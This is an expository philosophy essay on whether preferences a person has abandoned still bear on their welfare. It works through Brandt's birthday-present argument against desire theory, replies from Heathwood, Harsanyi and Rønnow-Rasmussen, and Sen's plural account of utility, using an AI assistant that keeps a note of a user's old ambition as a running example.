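# Do Preferences a Person Has Given Up Still Count? Welfare, Changing Desires and Systems That Serve Users for Years

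## When does a person count as having given up a preference?

A supplanted preference is a preference about the present or the future that a person once held and has since replaced with a different one. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences still matter to welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them. The disagreement bears on gifts and wills, and more recently on software that serves the same user for years. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant at eighteen to help them become a doctor. The assistant draws up a study plan and keeps a record of the goal. Four years later, the user wants to be a carpenter. If a place at medical school came up now, it would give the user what they once wanted most. Whether it would make their life better depends partly on what welfare is and partly on what has happened to the old wish since then.

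### How desires end

The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *Two Concepts of Utility* (1982), treated a desire as a disposition, not as an inner event like an itch. Wanting something means, roughly, being readier to do whatever seems likely to bring it about, pleased to learn that it will happen after all, and disappointed to learn that it will not. A person wants one thing more than another when these tendencies are stronger for it. A desire can therefore last through months in which the person never thinks of it, so silence is poor proof that it has gone. A person can also stop pursuing something and still want it. A user who has stopped studying chemistry but would be delighted by a letter of admission to medical school still wants to be a doctor, at least somewhat.

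Many changes of mind concern only means. Suppose the user wanted to practise medicine purely for a secure income close to home, then learned that local carpenters earn as much and find work sooner. The user might change plans while keeping the same goal. Welfare theorists therefore usually count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something at least partly for itself. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) gives the case of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She cancels the trip, and the snow that falls anyway does her no good. Brandt also objected that counting desires for means leads to double counting. Suppose a person wants outcome Z for itself and wants three other things only as steps towards it. The person wants another outcome, U, more than Z and can get it directly. If each step counted as a benefit, Z might bring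 four fulfilled desires and U only one, so the count would favour the outcome the person wants less.

The line between means and goals is not perfectly sharp. Heathwood mentions a father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card. That desire may be purely instrumental, yet it seems good for the father when the marks arrive. New information can also change the goal itself. A student who spends a month on a cancer ward may stop wanting to be a doctor altogether, without having learned that medicine was a bad way to reach some other goal. So new facts do not show that only a means has changed. That depends on whether the new plan is still meant to serve the old goal.

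Some desires stop because the person got what they wanted. In Brandt's example, a person who has just eaten a steak normally does not want another, and is less interested in fish or peanuts too. The appetite comes back, so an assistant that recorded "no longer likes steak" after a large dinner would have mistaken a temporary loss of appetite for a change of mind. Other desires continue after they are fulfilled. Feeding hungry people once does not obviously weaken the wish to do it again, and a philosopher who solves one problem still wants to solve more. People also often remain glad that they got what they wanted, which is itself a desire about the past. For these reasons Brandt declined to define the satisfaction of a desire as a drop in its strength.

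Only a replaced intrinsic desire raises the hard question about welfare. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, describes someone who in January 2010 wants to climb Mount Everest during 2012. In 2011 the desire turns into an aversion, and in 2012 somebody forces the person up the mountain anyway. The earlier desire is therefore fulfilled, in the year it was about, after the person has lost it. Less dramatic cases are common. Brandt lists the child who loses the ambition to be an airline pilot, the student whose sudden passion for Greek fades before he has mastered it, and the ageing person who loses interest in many pleasures and wants instead to contribute something to the world. *Preference Change* (2023), by Strohmaier and Messerli, argues against the possibility that deep wants never change and people only become better informed about how to satisfy them. That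 possibility suits the habit among economists of taking preferences as given. If it were true, every abandoned ambition would be a corrected plan, and no intrinsic desire would ever be replaced.

A person can seem to have replaced an old desire when they still have it but now want something else more. Rønnow-Rasmussen points out in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* that this explains much apparent change of mind just as well as the loss of the old desire does. A user who would still love to be a doctor, but would love to be a carpenter more, has given up neither desire. Brandt's account suggests a rough test, which is to see whether the person is pleased when offered the old thing without having to give up any of the new one.

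In the other case, the desire has faded and nothing has replaced it. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, imagines Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture and joins a Japanese company in the hope of a posting there. By his late twenties he has lost all interest. At thirty the company sends him to Japan for two years. Choo stipulates that Gary now has no desire either to go or to stay away. This makes the example useful, because any benefit from fulfilling his old wish can be considered separately from the effects of a present desire.

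### What makes a life go well

According to the desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Most of its defenders add that satisfying a stronger desire brings a larger benefit. Heathwood explains two ways to score a whole life on this basis: adding up its fulfilments and frustrations, or comparing possible lives by how much the person would like to lead each one as a whole. The results can differ because someone may prefer a life with fewer fulfilments. Changing preferences are a problem for both methods, because people revise their idea of a good life as well as their smaller wishes.

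The theory has spread widely among economists and philosophers. Much of its appeal comes from the idea, expressed by Heathwood, that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things that don't interest her and never will. This idea seems to count against old preferences, since the medical school place doesn't interest the carpenter.

On Brandt's rival view, the happiness theory, welfare consists of the experiences a person enjoys. A person is enjoying an experience if it makes them want it to continue for its own sake, as the taste of ice cream makes someone want to finish the dish. A happiness theorist advising the user would compare how the years in lecture halls and the years at a workbench would feel as the user lived through them. The user's ambition at eighteen would matter only through its effects, for instance if it left a lasting regret.

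Objective-list theories, a third approach, treat certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, as good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Choo notes that on such a view, people benefit at the times when they have these goods. A medical education might then be good for the reluctant carpenter because of the knowledge it brings, and having once longed for it would add nothing. But a list with a subjective item on it, Choo observes, faces the same puzzle about timing as the desire theory. Otherwise, the puzzle of supplanted preferences belongs mainly to the desire theory, since only that theory makes a person's wanting something the source of the benefit.

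### Fulfilment and the feeling of satisfaction

Desire theorists usually take the fulfilment of a desire to require only that what the person desired occurs. Brandt gives the example of wanting a friend in India to have received his letter last week. If the letter arrived, he has what he wanted, even if he never hears about it. A person can also enjoy getting something without enjoying having it. Brandt describes an opera-goer who has looked forward for years to a night at Covent Garden, is thrilled to be there at last, and then sits bored through a poor performance.

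The question about old preferences would hardly arise without the distinction between feeling satisfied and having a desire fulfilled. A person feels satisfied only if they still care, but a desire is fulfilled whenever the desired event occurs. The wish the user had at eighteen therefore comes true on the day they enrol, however little they now care about it. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers the objection that fulfilment might be a relation between a desire and its object, and that a past desire no longer exists to stand in any relation. He replies that people do want things for times when they may have stopped wanting them. Someone may want to give money to Oxfam later on even if by then they have grown too selfish to wish it, and we understand what it would be for that desire to come true. The reply seems right, though it shows only that an old desire can be fulfilled, not that anyone benefits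 when it is.

Choo gives the usual reason for accepting such a thin notion of fulfilment. If you want your friends not to mock you behind your back, it seems bad for you that they do, even if you never find out. But Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defends a version of desire theory on which welfare consists in believing that you are getting what you want, at the time you want it. On this version, abandoned desires have no direct effect on welfare.

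### Labels for preferences and times

It helps to distinguish when a person has a preference from the time the preference is about. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare introduced labels for this distinction, and Rønnow-Rasmussen adapted them.

- A *now-for-now* preference concerns the time at which the person has it. This morning the user wants to be in the workshop this morning.
- A *now-for-later* preference looks ahead. In Rønnow-Rasmussen's example, a patient wants today that the doctor will tell the truth at tomorrow's appointment.
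- A *past-for-now* preference belongs to an earlier time and concerns the present. At eighteen the user wanted to be in medical school at twenty-two, and the user is now twenty-two.

Time turns every now-for-later preference into a past-for-now one, whether or not the person changes their mind. A student who wanted medicine at eighteen and still wants it at twenty-two has a past-for-now preference and a now-for-now preference that agree. The difficulty begins when the person no longer has the preference or now has the opposite one. Calling a preference past-for-now leaves open whether fulfilling it is worth anything, so theories that disagree about that can use the same label.

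### Welfare, evidence and respect

When people say an old preference "still counts", they may mean that it tells us what the person wants now, that others owe it some respect, or that fulfilling it would make the person's life go better. These claims are independent, but people often treat an argument for one as support for another.

The least controversial use of a past preference is as evidence of what the person wants now or will want later. Brandt thought it strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago, unless he took it as evidence of this kind. Heathwood, who gives past desires no direct role in welfare, still calls them "often decent indicators" of present and future ones. If an assistant has a four-year-old note that a user wants to go to medical school, and the user hasn't mentioned the subject since, the assistant has some reason to rely on the note.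 That reason weakens as the note ages, and it mostly disappears once the user says plainly that they want to be a carpenter. The note might still be evidence of something more general, such as a liking for skilled manual work.

Respect is harder to separate from welfare, because people so often honour old wishes out of affection. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and does not care whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale, but she has recently changed her mind and now mildly prefers selling. Tom might think it paternalistic to keep the house for her sake, or might think that he has obligations to his sister as she is today and none to the person she was. These considerations may well decide what he should do, but they do not settle Rønnow-Rasmussen's question, which is whether fulfilling her old, stronger preference has any value in itself.

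Similarly, Brandt held that the law may have good reason to follow a dead person's known wishes when interpreting a will, because the practice lets living people control what happens to their estates. In his view, this does not show that the executor adds anything to the dead person's welfare. Heathwood likewise finds it unclear whether we follow people's wishes about their remains for their benefit or for some other reason.

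To isolate the question about welfare, suppose we know for certain that no trace of the user's old ambition survives, that nobody promised them anything, and that they would take no pleasure in the place at medical school. Would getting the place still be good for them, even slightly, because they once wanted it? Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying a past desire affects well-being even when the person no longer holds it. An example of Heathwood's suggests otherwise. A man has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but dreads it as the day approaches. It seems to be in his interest to stay on the ground, no matter how long or how strongly he wanted to jump. One might explain this by an unspoken condition in his original wish, that he should still want to jump when the day came. Brandt responded to changing desires more drastically,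 by giving up the desire theory he had once defended.

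## Why did Brandt think changing desires defeat the desire theory of welfare?

Brandt defended the desire theory in a 1966 essay, "The Concept of Welfare", and by 1982 he was arguing against it. Commentators disagree about when he changed his mind. Heathwood says Brandt still defended the theory in 1979, citing the sixth chapter of that year's *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, and places the change in "Two Concepts of Utility". But the book's thirteenth chapter, on welfare, shows that Brandt had given up the theory by 1979 at the latest. In the 1998 reissue, the chapter opens with a section called "The Objection to Desire Theories" and then turns to the measurement of happiness. The objection was already in the original edition, since Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* cites pages 247 to 253 of the 1979 printing for the difficulty that changing desires create.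 Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* also refers readers to the thirteenth chapter for Brandt's comparison of the two theories.

The sixth chapter probably caused the confusion. It ends by discussing rational desires and the concept of the intrinsically good. Heathwood takes the chapter to offer a theory of welfare that counts only rational desires, roughly the ones a person would have if fully informed. But a philosopher can think that rational desires show what is worth wanting and still measure how well someone's life goes by their happiness, and the order of Brandt's chapters suggests that he did. Piper also lists an unpublished 1980 paper by Brandt with the same title as the 1966 essay, which probably added to the confusion.

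### The test a theory of welfare has to pass

Utilitarians judge acts, laws and institutions by how much welfare they produce, so they have to say what welfare is. Brandt, writing for utilitarians, tested an account of welfare by asking whether we could use it to work out, in principle, which of two acts would benefit a person more if we knew everything about that person, including their future.

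On the happiness theory, we can say what it means to do the best for someone over their lifetime. Brandt imagines choosing between acts A and B for another person's benefit. For each future moment, we ask how happy that person would be after A and how happy after B. We plot the difference on a graph, above the axis when A leaves them happier and below it when B does, and then compare the two areas. We need to know what the person will want at various times, because this affects what they will enjoy, but the desires themselves don't enter the sum. Brandt's point was that we know what we would be trying to measure, even though measuring it would be hard in practice.

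He then gave the desire theorist an equally full record of the person's intrinsic desires at every moment of life, and of how each act would affect them. Each desire gets a number for its strength, which Brandt suggested deriving from the person's choices between gambles, using the method of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A desire is still a disposition, and its fulfilment still means only that what the person wanted occurs.

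Brandt knew that desire theorists might want a narrower definition, one requiring that the person be alive when the desired event occurs, believe that it has occurred, or get some pleasure from it. He thought they certainly needed some restriction to deal with altruism. If I give money to a charity because I want to help the hungry, fulfilling that desire seems to benefit the hungry more obviously than it benefits me. Brandt credits Mark Overvold with the argument that if fulfilling any desire made a person better off, no successful, deliberate act could be a sacrifice. But none of these restrictions settles which desires to count when a person wants different things at different times, so Brandt set them aside.

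Acts can also change desires. If we start someone on morphine, they will want more of it. Should we judge the act by the desires they will have if we do it, or by the desires they would have had otherwise? Brandt answered "presumably the former", provided that we also count the change in desires as one of the act's consequences, since people often want not to have certain desires. He didn't pursue the problem, and his main argument requires only that desires change by themselves.

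### The birthday present

In Brandt's example, a father is choosing a present for his son's twentieth birthday, which is a week away. The son has recently become keen on learning Greek and says he would like a Greek lexicon. The father is also considering a ten-speed bicycle, which costs about the same. Brandt assigns strengths to the son's desires to own each present and be able to use it. From age 6 to 18, his desire for the bicycle has a strength of 10 and his desire for the lexicon 0. From 19 until some time after 20, the lexicon is at 15 and the bicycle at 5. After that, the lexicon drops to 1 and the bicycle stays at 5.

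Which present fulfils the son's desires best? Brandt describes four ways to decide, with two versions of the last:

- (a) add up the strength of each desire over the son's whole life;
- (b) add up only the desires from the moment of decision onwards;
- (c) add up only the desires from the event onwards, here the birthday;
- (d) don't add anything up, and use only the desires at the decision, or only those at the event.

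He doesn't work out the totals, and his figures leave two dates open. Suppose, for illustration, that the passion for Greek covers ages 19, 20 and 21, and that both desires end on the son's twenty-fifth birthday. We can score each desire once for every year of age. Over the whole life, the bicycle scores 10 a year for thirteen years and 5 a year for the next six, a total of 160. The lexicon scores 15 a year for three years and 1 a year for three more, a total of 48. If we count only from the twentieth birthday, the bicycle scores 5 a year for five years, a total of 25, and the lexicon scores 15 a year for two years and 1 a year for three, a total of 33.

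| Procedure | Desires that count | Bicycle | Lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The whole life | 160 | 48 |
| (b) | From the decision onwards | 25 | 33 |
| (c) | From the birthday onwards | 25 | 33 |
| (d) | At the decision, or on the birthday | 5 | 15 |

The totals for (b) and (c) ignore the single week between the decision and the birthday.

Only the whole-life sum favours the bicycle, and 130 of its 160 points come from before the son turned 19. Much of the case for the bicycle is therefore that he wanted it badly as a boy. He still wants it a little at twenty, so he wouldn't mind the gift. But the sum would count his boyhood desire in the same way if he had come to dislike cycling slightly.

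The result for (b) and (c) depends on how long the desires last. From age 22 onwards, the bicycle gains four points a year on the lexicon. If both desires lasted until the son's twenty-seventh birthday, the two presents would tie at 35. If they lasted until he was seventy, the bicycle would score 250 and the lexicon 78. That may be the right result, since it counts in a present's favor that he will go on wanting it for fifty years. But the father then can't choose between the presents without predicting what his son will want in old age.

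### Should the past count?

Brandt saw one advantage in adding up desires over the whole life. We think the gift of a lexicon is better justified if the son is still glad of it five years later than if his gladness lasts a day, and the sum reflects this. But he objected that the sum is complicated and "artificial". It makes the gift's value depend on how long the son wanted it beforehand and how long he was glad of it afterwards, even if he hardly ever thought about it before receiving it and never did after. It also sets no limit on when a desired event must happen, so events after a person's death could add to their welfare. Brandt said he felt no inclination to maximise welfare in that sense.

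Counting only desires from the decision onwards is simpler than counting past ones too. Brandt also thought it common sense that what someone didn't want at eight is no clue to what we should give him at twenty. That is true, but it treats past desires only as evidence. To answer a desire theorist who counts them for their own sake, we need a reason why fulfilling an old desire has no value in itself, and Brandt thought the desire theory gave none.

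Brandt compared the desire theory with the happiness theory, which easily explains why we ignore the past when deciding what to do. Yesterday's happiness was as good as today's, but we can't change how much of it there was. We can, however, still fulfil some past desires. If the son wanted at ten to have a bicycle at some time or other, getting one at twenty fulfils that desire. If fulfilment requires only that the desired event occur, it isn't obvious why the desire must still exist at the time. So a desire theorist who wants to ignore past desires needs another reason for doing so.

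This is the strongest part of Brandt's argument because it relies on an attractive feature of the desire theory, which is that things a person never experiences, such as mockery behind their back, can be good or bad for them. If a person's welfare doesn't depend on experiencing what they desired, it doesn't seem to depend much on their still being interested in it either. A desire theorist can reply that a person who is unaware of the mockery still wants not to be mocked, whereas the son at twenty may no longer want a bicycle. But this reply adds a claim about welfare that the bare definition of fulfilment doesn't support.

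Brandt also discussed a case, from the philosophers Derek Parfit and James Griffin, in which ignoring past desires seems wrong. A man who has rebelled against his religious upbringing spends most of his life wanting nobody to call a priest when he is dying. On his deathbed he weakens, as he feared he would, and asks for one. If we ignore every desire he had before the moment of decision, we send for the priest. If we add up his desires over his lifetime, we would probably refuse, because decades of opposition would outweigh a few hours of wanting a priest unless that final wish was extraordinarily strong. Brandt said some people would be uncomfortable ignoring the old wish.

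Many people do feel this discomfort, but its source isn't clear. Someone might hesitate to send for the priest because the man's earlier convictions deserve respect, or because he had asked his family to be firm with him. Neither reason implies that he would be better off dying without a priest. Brandt remarked that a person who cared only about the man's happiness might well send for one. He used the case only to show that ignoring past desires altogether isn't "definitively convincing". Rønnow-Rasmussen complains that Brandt never explains this "altogether". The word suggests that past desires should count for something, but perhaps less than present ones, and none of Brandt's four procedures gives them a reduced weight.

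A desire theorist could reply that the dying man wouldn't want what he requests if he were thinking clearly. Many desire theorists count only such corrected or "ideal" desires, and Brandt noted that this would avoid the awkward result in the sceptic's case. But it is less useful as a general answer, because although fear may distort what a dying man wants, the son who gives up Greek need not be frightened, confused or misinformed. Heathwood points out that a fully informed person can change their intrinsic preferences without being incoherent. So theorists who count only ideal desires still have to decide which of them count when they change.

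The reasons for ignoring desires from before the decision also apply to desires that end between the decision and the event. If the son lost interest in Greek during the week before his birthday, the wish he had when his father ordered the lexicon would be a past desire by the time he opened it. Brandt therefore thought that anyone who adopts (b) should prefer (c). In practice, the two usually lead to the same choice, since a giver mostly has to rely on what the recipient says at the time. They can differ a good deal when years pass between the decision and its effects, as usually happens with a will.

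### Why not use the desires of a single moment?

If we consider the son's desires at only one time, we can choose the stronger one without adding up years in which he never thought about the gift. In the birthday case, his desire for the lexicon is stronger by 15 to 5, both at the time of the decision and on the birthday. But this method ignores his future desires as well as his past ones.

Brandt tested this with the example of a couple who badly want an expensive wedding, both when they book it and on the day. From then on, they strongly wish they had spent the money on durable goods. If only the desires on the day count, the regret is irrelevant, however long it lasts. Brandt expected some philosophers to reject that, and he seems to have agreed with them that a definition of welfare shouldn't make later desires "matters of indifference".

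A desire theorist could instead rely on later desires and ask which of the possible lives a person would prefer at the very end, looking back. Brandt found this no better. Suppose we give someone a thing he likes very much and is glad to have for many years, but near the end of his life he wishes intensely that he had lived a spartan life of pure intellectual achievement instead. Brandt didn't believe that we made a mistake in giving it to him. The example is a good argument against treating preferences at the final moment as decisive. It also supports a broader suspicion that what a person wants at any single moment can't settle how good all the other moments of his life were.

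It is also unclear what counts as the moment of the event. A wedding lasts an afternoon, but the son would have the lexicon for years. So Brandt suggested perhaps averaging the strength of his desire over the whole time he has it. Averaging has a problem that Brandt doesn't mention. Suppose the bicycle lasts five years, during which the son wants it at 5. The lexicon lasts fifty years, and he wants it at 15 for the first two and at 1 for the rest. The bicycle then has the higher average, 5 against about 1.6, although the lexicon has the higher total, 78 against 25. The lexicon's average is low because he goes on wanting it mildly for so long.

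Brandt expected the most sympathy for the version that counts the recipient's desires at the time of the decision. When I act for you, I adopt your current priorities, so I ignore your past wishes if you do and consider your future desires if you care about them. This is clearly an appealing way to treat other adults, but it has a problem as a definition of welfare when a person's own priorities include getting as much welfare as possible over a lifetime. To act on that priority, they would need to know which of their desires to count, which is the question the definition was supposed to answer.

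Harsanyi nevertheless thought that something like this answered Brandt. He proposed that a person's welfare is how far their life, as it is now and as they can reasonably expect it to become, satisfies their present informed preferences. Past and future preferences don't count, so it doesn't matter that preferences change. But an example of Heathwood's shows the danger of relying on present preferences alone. He imagines that his desire for pushpin, a simple children's game, will last one more day, and that he will then want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin permanently in place of poetry would not be good for him, even though it is what he wants today. Harsanyi could reply that most people now also want their future wishes to be fulfilled. That works for prudent people, but his account would still count a lifetime of pushpin as good for someone who wants it today and doesn't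 care about their future wishes.

### Is "artificial" a refutation?

Brandt rejected the whole-life sum mainly because he thought it was artificial, and he objected to the sums that start at the decision or the event for much the same reason. "Artificial" could refer to several faults, not all of them serious.

Any problem of complexity also applies to the happiness theory, which requires us to add up values for every remaining moment of a person's life, and then for everyone else the act affects. Having to choose a unit of time isn't a serious problem either. Brandt wonders in passing whether to take a reading of the son's desires every day or every hour. Counting days instead of years would multiply both whole-life totals by about 365 and leave the bicycle ahead by the same proportion.

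A more serious difficulty is whether the numbers can be added. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method shows how strong a person's desires are relative to one another at one time, but it leaves the unit open, so a 10 at the age of eight need not represent as strong a desire as a 10 at twenty. If we decided that the child's units were worth a tenth of the adult's, the bicycle's whole-life total would fall from 160 to 43 and the lexicon would win with 48. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* describes such comparisons, even within one person's life, as a notorious challenge for social choice theory. Brandt, however, let the desire theorist have the numbers for the sake of argument. He could hardly refuse, since his own theory needs similar comparisons. He says we have to rely on memory to find out whether an experience last year was more pleasant than one today, for instance by recalling how frustrated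 we were when the earlier one stopped or how much we would have paid to continue it.

Brandt was most bothered that the sums give weight to years in which nothing happened in the person's mind. A wish that the son forgot about for most of his childhood counts in full for every year. This will seem absurd to anyone who thinks that welfare consists of experiences. But a desire theorist rejects that view and can answer that the son had the disposition all along. So far, calling the sums "artificial" is only a complaint, and it depends on sympathy with the rival theory.

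A desire theorist might agree that a present isn't better for someone simply because they waited longer for it. They could then stop multiplying strength by time and, for example, give each desire the highest strength it ever reached. The lexicon would then beat the bicycle by 15 to 10. But suppose that at six the boy wanted a toy fire engine at a strength of 20. On this method, the fire engine is the best present for his twentieth birthday, so ignoring duration doesn't stop the theory from counting outdated desires.

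The difficulty for the desire theory is that if past desires count, we may have to give people things they no longer care about, and if they don't count, the theory's defenders have to explain why. This is a more serious objection than the charge of artificiality, but it doesn't refute the theory. Brandt argued by elimination, which works only if the list of options is complete. He acknowledged this by concluding only that none of the specific forms of the theory turned out to be "very attractive".

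### Why happiness seemed better

After going through the procedures, Brandt wrote, "Perhaps the despised happiness theory is not so bad after all." He then raised an objection on behalf of the desire theorist. Because Brandt defines enjoyment partly in terms of wanting an experience to continue, the desire theorist could object that the happiness theory is just another desire theory, limited to desires about experiences, and needs to be defended against all the others.

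Brandt answered that his happiness theory isn't, strictly speaking, a desire theory. On his view, an experience has value because the person wants it to continue, whereas on a desire theory it has value because the person wants it. He immediately admitted that this was a fine distinction and that it would be a mistake to rely on it. Harsanyi later went slightly further than Brandt had, crediting him with showing convincingly that the happiness theory is equivalent to one version of the preference theory.

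Brandt compared his own theory with the procedures he had rejected. Like (c), it ignores what people wanted before the event, apart from any pleasure they got from looking forward to it. It counts later desires only when they affect the person's experience. Someone who regrets the expensive wedding loses welfare through the pangs of regret they feel, while someone who never thinks back on it loses nothing, even if they would be sorry if they did. Brandt said that in this respect his theory was rather like using the desires at the time of the event.

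This makes his treatment of that procedure look uneven. He objected that looking only at the wedding day leaves out the couple's later wish that they had spent the money differently. But the happiness theory also leaves out that wish whenever they aren't thinking about it. A hedonist can reply that an unfelt regret does no harm, but so can a desire theorist who looks only at the day of the event, and Brandt didn't explain why the reply should be more convincing from the hedonist.

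The comparison also shows how Brandt's theory avoids the problem of changing desires. Robert McNaughton had earlier defined one moment as happier than another if the person preferred it for its own sake, but his definition didn't specify when the person had to have that preference. Brandt objected that people don't rank their experiences consistently over time. Seasickness, for example, seems less terrible when you are planning the next voyage than it did on the last one. Changing preferences are therefore a problem for hedonists too, and Brandt dealt with it by counting only how much an experience makes you want it to continue while you are having it. A desire theorist can also specify a time without accepting that only experiences matter. Heathwood does this by counting a desire as satisfied only if the person gets the thing while wanting it.

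Brandt gave other reasons for preferring the happiness theory. One was that it fits many philosophers' intuition that only experience can be worth having for itself, but desire theorists dispute that intuition. He also thought we want things for themselves only because they were pleasant in the past, or resembled or became associated with something pleasant. Harsanyi disagreed. He observed that people pleased by their team's victory are pleased because they already wanted the team to win, and that curiosity can move us whether or not we expect to enjoy the answer. Even if Brandt was right about where desires come from, it wouldn't follow that their fulfilment matters only when it is pleasant. For example, a man might have come to love chess because his father gave him sweets when he won, but now care a great deal about playing well.

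The happiness and desire theories have different practical implications, and some of Brandt's examples favour the happiness theory. In one, parents pity their neighbours because the neighbours' son has taken up motorcycle repair. Their own child learns to look down on that kind of work, tries hard to avoid it, and gets little enjoyment from succeeding. The child fulfilled a strong desire, but might have been happy repairing motorcycles. A desire theorist could object that such an aversion is irrational and shouldn't count. Brandt accepted that this would bring the two theories closer, though he doubted they would ever match exactly.

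Other cases are harder for the happiness theory. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows it, and he suspects that many of our preferences are like this and are among those we are least ready to give up. On the happiness theory, fulfilling them does a person good only if it leads to some enjoyment. Harsanyi adds that people want real success and real affection, and wouldn't settle for an illusion that felt exactly the same. Brandt was aware of the problem. A man may enjoy talking to someone only because he wrongly believes that the other person respects him. Brandt said that anyone troubled by this could treat the happiness theory as a first approximation, though he thought it was quite a close one. He didn't say what the corrected version would be. A version that gave weight to what people would enjoy if they knew the truth would lose some of the simplicity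 that he saw as the happiness theory's advantage.

### Keeping the theory for stable desires

Brandt left desire theorists one option, which was to apply the theory only where the relevant desire stays about the same over time. If the son had wanted the lexicon more than the bicycle all his life and always would, the lexicon would come out ahead under every procedure, and nobody would have to choose between procedures. Desire theorists might argue that such cases are the most common and the most important. They could then go by what a person wants at the time of decision, which Brandt thought was a reasonably good guide in stable cases and not a bad rule of thumb for making people happy.

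Stable cases may not be common enough, and Brandt himself warned against underestimating how much desires change. Passing changes, such as the loss of appetite after a steak, are not a problem for this more limited theory, because the pattern of wanting is stable. Lasting changes are a problem, because the theory applies only to stable desires. When someone who longed to be a doctor becomes a contented carpenter, the theory does not determine whether a place at medical school would do them any good.

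## What does Sen's plural account of utility imply for abandoned preferences?

Each of Brandt's procedures gives each present a single score. Brandt mentions that G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall thought knowledge, friendship and virtuous action were good, as well as pleasure, but he chose to ignore views of that kind. Even Moore and Rashdall believed that each of these things has some amount of goodness, and that we should produce as much goodness as possible. In *Plural Utility* (1981), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed treating utility as a list of several components instead of a single number. He explained how to rank lives without a single number in *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Tanner Lectures at Cambridge. His examples of the method aren't about people who have changed their minds, so its consequences for abandoned preferences are an inference from what he wrote.

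### Ranking lives without adding up

Sen separates the question of which things are valuable in a life from the question of how valuable each one is. He calls the things that matter for their own sake "objects of value". If only pleasure matters for its own sake, then a high income is not an object of value, however much pleasure it brings.

An answer to the first question already lets us rank some lives. One life is better than another if it has more of some object of value and no less of any other. Sen calls this ranking the "dominance partial ordering". It is partial because it leaves two lives unranked when each has more of something than the other. Economists reason the same way when they call a change an improvement if it gives somebody more utility and nobody less.

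Suppose the user who once wanted to be a doctor can now lead any of three lives. At eighteen they also wanted to work in a hospital for its own sake, and they no longer want that either. Assume for the moment that three things matter: enjoyment, the fulfilment of present desires and the fulfilment of past ones. The figures are illustrative.

| Life | Enjoyment | Present desires | Past desires |
|---|---|---|---|
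| Doctor | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Carpenter in a workshop | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Carpenter in a hospital | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The hospital carpenter's life is better than the workshop carpenter's because it is better in one respect and equal in the others. Neither carpenter's life ranks above or below the doctor's.

Unranked lives are not equally good. If the doctor's life were exactly as good as the workshop carpenter's, anything better than the workshop would also be better than the doctor's life. The hospital job is better than the workshop, but it isn't better than the doctor's life.

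This method avoids some of the problems with units in Brandt's sums. Adding across the rows gives the doctor 15, the workshop carpenter 15 and the hospital carpenter 18. If we measured past desires on a scale a hundred times finer, the doctor would have by far the highest total. The dominance ranking would stay the same, since it depends only on the order within each column. But someone still has to fill in the columns. If the user wanted to be a pilot at eight and a doctor at eighteen, we need to know how much each ambition adds to the last column. We could give every age its own column, but then we could rank very few pairs of lives.

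### Past desires as one component

If past desires are one component of utility, then fulfilling an abandoned desire makes a life better whenever it makes no other component worse. Choo's Gary lost interest in Japan years before his company sent him there. Suppose he would enjoy two years in Japan exactly as much as two years at home, and his present desires favour neither. On the plural account he is better off going, just because he wanted to at twenty-one. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has to remove past desires from the components of utility. Giving them very little weight, as a compromise between counting them fully and ignoring them, doesn't avoid the result, because dominance applies however little a component matters.

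The effect is larger when old and new desires conflict. In Heathwood's example, a man who wanted to skydive on his fortieth birthday has come to dread it. Staying on the ground would be better for his enjoyment and his present desires, but jumping would satisfy his old desire, so the two options are unranked. They would stay unranked even if he were more terrified, and even if the old desire were a passing whim from his twenties rather than a lifelong ambition. Yet it seems clear that he should stay on the ground.

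Rønnow-Rasmussen gives an example that raises a similar problem. He imagines choosing between a world whose inhabitants have the pleasant experiences they want and a world where everyone has died, but which contains the things the dead once wanted. If we count past preferences purely by strength, the empty world could come out ahead, which he finds counter-intuitive. Dominance ranks neither world above the other, though most people would want a theory of value to rank the empty world lower.

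These results fit Sen's view that dominance was very unlikely to settle all the comparisons we want to make, and that we would also have to reason about the relative importance of the different objects of value. So a list of components shows which cases we can settle first, but we still have to weigh old desires against new ones.

We could also settle conflicts by priority. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that a plural theory can rank everything if it puts its criteria in a hierarchy. Suppose past desires matter only when two lives are otherwise equal. The hospital carpenter then comes first, the workshop carpenter second and the doctor last, and the skydiver stays on the ground. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers a similar rule, on which fulfilling a past preference has value only if it frustrates no present one. He objects that if something is valuable in itself,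 its value can't depend on whether it conflicts with something else. The hierarchy avoids this objection, because the old desire keeps its value even when a present one outranks it. But the hierarchy still implies that Gary would be slightly better off in Japan.

Sen also notes in a footnote that dominance is hard to apply to anything that is sometimes good and sometimes bad. Fulfilling a past desire seems to be such a thing. It does Gary no harm, but it is awful for Dorsey's climber, who is forced up Everest after coming to hate the idea. Sen suspects that most such cases involve things that are good or bad only as means, and that we can often avoid the problem by looking deeper. That seems right about the climber. He suffers because he has to do something he now hates, and the column for present desires already includes that.

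### Does fulfilling a desire belong on the list at all?

Sen doubted that even present desires should be included. He thought happiness was clearly an object of value, though not the only one, but he called the fulfilment of desire "very limited, if it is such an object at all".

His main reason was that desiring something is different from valuing it. A person can want something without thinking it worth having, or want it more than they think it is worth. Sen thought "I desire this because I value it" made sense, but found "I value this because I desire it" perplexing. The second remark is even stranger in the past tense. If the carpenter said that a place at medical school was worth having because they used to want one, we would expect them to give a further reason.

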